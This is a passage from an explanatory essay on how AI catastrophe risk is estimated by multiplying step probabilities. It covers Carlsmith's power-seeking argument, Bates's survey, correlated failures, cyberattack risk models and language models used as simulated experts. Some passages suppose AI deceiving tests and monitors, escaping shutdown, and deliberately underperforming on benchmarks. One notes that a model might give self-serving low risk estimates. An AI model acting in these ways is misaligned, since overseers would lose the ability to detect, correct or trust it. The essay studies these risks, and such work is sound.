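| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
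| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to about 10%. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which builds on this argument, found no published account of which steps had changed. The changes may have been small, since raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the total without moving any of them by more than 12 percentage points. Without a record of the new probabilities, nobody can later work out which of Carlsmith's judgements improved.

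The geologist's factors are better suited to multiplication than Carlsmith's steps. Petroleum can't collect without a reservoir and a trap, so no other route leads to a discovery. The factors also describe rock that is already there, and a dry hole often shows which one failed. Carlsmith's steps are future events that people can react to as each one happens, and AI might cause a catastrophe by a route that skips some of them.

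### Finding the disagreement

Splitting helps people see where they disagree. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming somebody invents artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe for the whole group and 29.6% for those 14.

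The whole group and the experts differed most on whether an AI that had started to seize power would go on to disempower humanity, with average estimates of 57.0% and 75.9%. Bates thinks this step explains almost all of the gap between their overall estimates, but it explains only a little over half. Replacing the whole group's 57.0% with the experts' 75.9% raises the product of its estimates from 18.7% to 24.9%. Still, this step matters enough that the two groups should debate whether people could contain a hostile AI rather than whether companies would build one.

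Splitting a catastrophe into steps also lets specialists judge the parts they know about. A security researcher can estimate whether an AI model could break into a company's network without having a view on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report a small test of this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them along with the reasons given. The expert objected to all three. The test had only one reviewer, but it's hard to imagine a similar test for a single overall estimate, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe.

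The third advantage is that forecasters doing a lookback can check the early steps before any catastrophe happens. If the first four of Carlsmith's steps happened, his estimates for the remaining two would imply a 38% chance of catastrophe. If decades passed and nobody could build the AI described in his first step, he would have to lower his overall estimate.

None of this shows that the product is more accurate than a direct guess. Bates also asked respondents for the overall probability directly, and the averages were 23.2% for the whole group and 39.1% for the experts. Splitting therefore lowered the estimate by about a fifth for the whole group and a quarter for the experts. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, but a forecaster who gets two different answers knows that at least one needs correcting.

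### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct if each estimate fully accounts for the earlier steps having happened. People find this hard and often estimate each step by itself.

Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a developer's tests miss that a model is dangerous, monitoring misses what it does after release, and people fail to shut it down in time. All three failures depend on how good AI is at deceiving people. There is a 25% chance that it is very good, in which case each failure has an 80% chance of happening. Otherwise each has a 20% chance.

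Considered alone, each failure has a probability of 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%, and three of them multiply to 4.3%. The correct figure is 0.25 × 0.8³ + 0.75 × 0.2³ = 13.4%, about three times as high. Each failure is evidence that AI is good at deception, so it makes the next one more likely:

| Failure | Considered alone | Given the earlier failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tests miss the danger | 35% | 35% |
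| Monitoring misses it | 35% | 54% |
| Shutdown fails | 35% | 71% |
| All three | 4.3% | 13.4% |

The gap grows with the number of steps. Six failures of the same kind would multiply to 0.18%, when the correct figure is 6.6%.

Oil companies account for a shared cause by giving the play, the geology that several prospects have in common, a factor of its own. An AI analyst could do the same by first estimating how likely AI is to be good at deception, then estimating the probability of each failure twice, once assuming it is and once assuming it isn't. Links between failures can also lower the total probability rather than raise it. If an early failure frightens governments into acting, later ones become less likely than they looked in isolation.

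*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such models. Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified". For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection. Estimating the dependence between every pair of parameters would be a lot of work, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45.

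### Cautious numbers and missing routes

People also give probabilities that are too close to the middle of the range. If they are nearly sure of every step, this makes the product of those probabilities too low, an error that oil explorers call "death by 0.9".

Shading has the opposite effect if the argument has one very weak step. Suppose the true probability is 95% for each of five steps and 0.1% for the sixth, so the total is 0.08%. Someone who estimates 80% for each of the first five and 5% for the sixth gets 1.6%, about 20 times too high.

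Each added step gives people another chance to skew the estimate. If a forecaster splits a step with a 40% chance into two equally likely parts, each part needs a probability of about 63% to keep the product the same. Writing 50% for both lowers the product to 25%, even though the forecaster has no new information. But a more detailed description can also make an event seem more likely, so the net effect of adding steps is hard to predict.

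Any route left off the list gets a probability of zero. If the listed route has a 5% chance and ten unlisted routes each have an independent 1% chance, the total probability is 14%. Engineers can add a "leak" term for causes they haven't listed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term matters but set it to zero for simplicity.

The estimate also depends on whether the forecaster lists the steps that lead to catastrophe or the steps needed to avoid it. Carlsmith listed what has to go wrong. Someone else could list six things that all have to go right to avoid catastrophe, give each a generous 90%, and find a 47% chance of catastrophe. Neither list looks unreasonable on its own, so a forecaster should try both before trusting the result.

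### Bates's low-risk worlds

Bates argues that uncertainty about the steps makes a low risk more likely than a single average suggests. A computer picked one survey answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to study why we see no aliens.

Bates treats each result as a world we might be living in. About half of these worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%, far below the 18.7% from multiplying the averages.

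The results tend to be low because a high estimate for one step can't offset a low estimate for another. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Lowering one step to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, but raising that step to 100% increases the product only to 7.8%.

This is a good argument about what most of the worlds look like, but it doesn't make 1.6% the probability of catastrophe. About 5% of the worlds have a risk of at least 50%, and they alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the average. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the ordinary average over all the worlds.

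Suppose a prospect lies in an undrilled basin that is equally likely to be good, giving the prospect a 38% chance of success, or poor, giving it 2%. The ordinary average is 20%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 10%. A company that drilled one such prospect in each of 100 separate basins would expect 20 discoveries, so 20% is the right number for its budget. Bates accepts that people can reasonably dispute which average to use, and cares more about the spread between the high and low estimates. With a spread this wide, the company would pay well to learn which kind of basin it had. Bates similarly wants funders to spend much more on finding out whether AI risk is high or low.

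The method also mixes answers from different people, which removes any correlation between one person's answers. Suppose one respondent gives 90% to each of three steps and another gives 10% to each. Multiplying each person's answers gives 73% and 0.1%, an average of 36.5%. Picking each step's answer at random from either person gives an average of 12.5%. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and says fixing this needs a better statistician.

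The effect remained when Bates merged the six steps into four. Very low risks became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed. The shorter version still followed Carlsmith's basic argument, though. Bates had searched for other models with explicit steps and probabilities, but found only ten reviews that put new numbers into Carlsmith's model.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Newer risk models apply the multiplication to narrower events. In Murray and colleagues' method, the expected yearly damage from one type of cyberattack is

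attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 criminal groups each attack ten times a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of the four numbers by a fifth, the expected damage roughly doubles to $104 million.

The researchers split the chance of success into the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving through it. They estimate a baseline without AI, mostly from past attacks. They then ask experts how each number would change if an AI model could solve a benchmark task of a certain difficulty. The experts follow the IDEA protocol, in which they answer, discuss and answer again. A computer draws values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to get a distribution for the total. Each run takes every value from the same expert, which avoids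 the mixing of experts in Bates's method.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) completed nine such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. One covers criminals who break into a small company, steal and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom. It has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and reasons, and then do it again after the discussion. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

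In seven of the nine models, giving attackers the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage. The best systems then solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 12.5% of those on BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. The expected damage was much higher still for an AI that could solve every task. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

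The models deal with part of the dependence problem by having experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded. In the deception example, accounting for only the previous failure gives 35% × 54% × 54% = 10%, most of the way from 4.3% to the correct 13.4%. Conditioning on AI ability also helps, since ability affects many steps at once. But the models leave out other links, such as more criminals joining in when attacks succeed more often.

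One shared error could affect all nine models. If testers fail to draw out everything an AI system can do, or the system deliberately underperforms, its benchmark scores will be too low, and so will every estimate based on them.

The models are also weakest on the largest losses. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average damage, so they can miss rare attacks that do far more harm than usual. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these attacks separately, and anyone estimating a catastrophe would have to start with that separate model.

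*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of generators and breakers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Its method therefore uses broad probability bands instead of exact probabilities. Assessors also work through a structured list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access, which should help them miss fewer routes to catastrophe.

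Bands avoid the false precision of a figure like 5.1%, but the relative uncertainty grows quickly when an analyst multiplies them. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the product could be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

### Language models as experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine cyber models. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts, each of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 told to answer as a particular kind of specialist. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

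Both groups estimated the ransomware model, so their estimates can be compared. For probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the humans on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so if three quantities are each 70% too low, the total is too low by a factor of about 37. The humans' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

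The simulated experts also sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less, which makes little sense when the stronger system can do everything the weaker one can. In the two models where the best AI of 2025 appeared to lower the risk, the experts had argued that the tools would get in attackers' way. But they had also replaced lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more even ones, which lowers the average even if nothing about the attacks has changed. The apparent fall in risk is therefore weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

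The humans made mistakes too. One person's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

Simulated experts are attractive because real ones are scarce. According to Jackson and colleagues, few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity or biology well enough to give useful estimates. Some workshop participants suggested superforecasters as a partial substitute, but others doubted that they could judge such technical steps. Simulated experts are cheap and available in any number, but they share training data, so five of them may provide much less information than five independent experts. Asking language models how dangerous language models are is also circular. A model that recognised the purpose of the questions might have a reason to give low estimates.

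Agreement with humans would not show that the simulated experts are accurate, because the human answers are untested too. Murray and colleagues found that an earlier version of their simulated experts agreed closely with one of two human groups and gave similar answers with either of two benchmarks. These results show consistency, but a geologist who overrates every prospect by the same amount is also consistent.

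### Comparing the models with events

As of September 2026, nobody had checked these models' overall estimates against outcomes. Jackson and colleagues write that insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but AI risk modelling has no equivalent check. Ordinary cyberattacks happen often enough to keep statistics on, but victims hide them, damage figures vary widely between sources, and investigators often can't tell whether the attackers used AI.

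Workshop participants thought that many current models give something like a lower bound, because they cover only a few of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can help a government compare two precautions, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release. The participants also favoured building several models with different structures. If two models give different estimates of the total damage but both show that one safeguard prevents more of it than another, a government can still use that result.

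Researchers can test single steps sooner than the whole sequence. An uplift study measures how much AI helps with a task by comparing volunteers who attempt it with AI and volunteers who attempt it without. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such studies begin, so that they can do a proper lookback, comparing predictions with results, for at least a few of their numbers.

One of their models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks that both steal and encrypt data. Security companies could check this. If the attacks don't increase that much, the researchers will know which factor to re-examine. Such an increase would give them more reason to trust their ransomware estimates, but not Carlsmith's 40% for the step from harmful AI to the permanent loss of human power.
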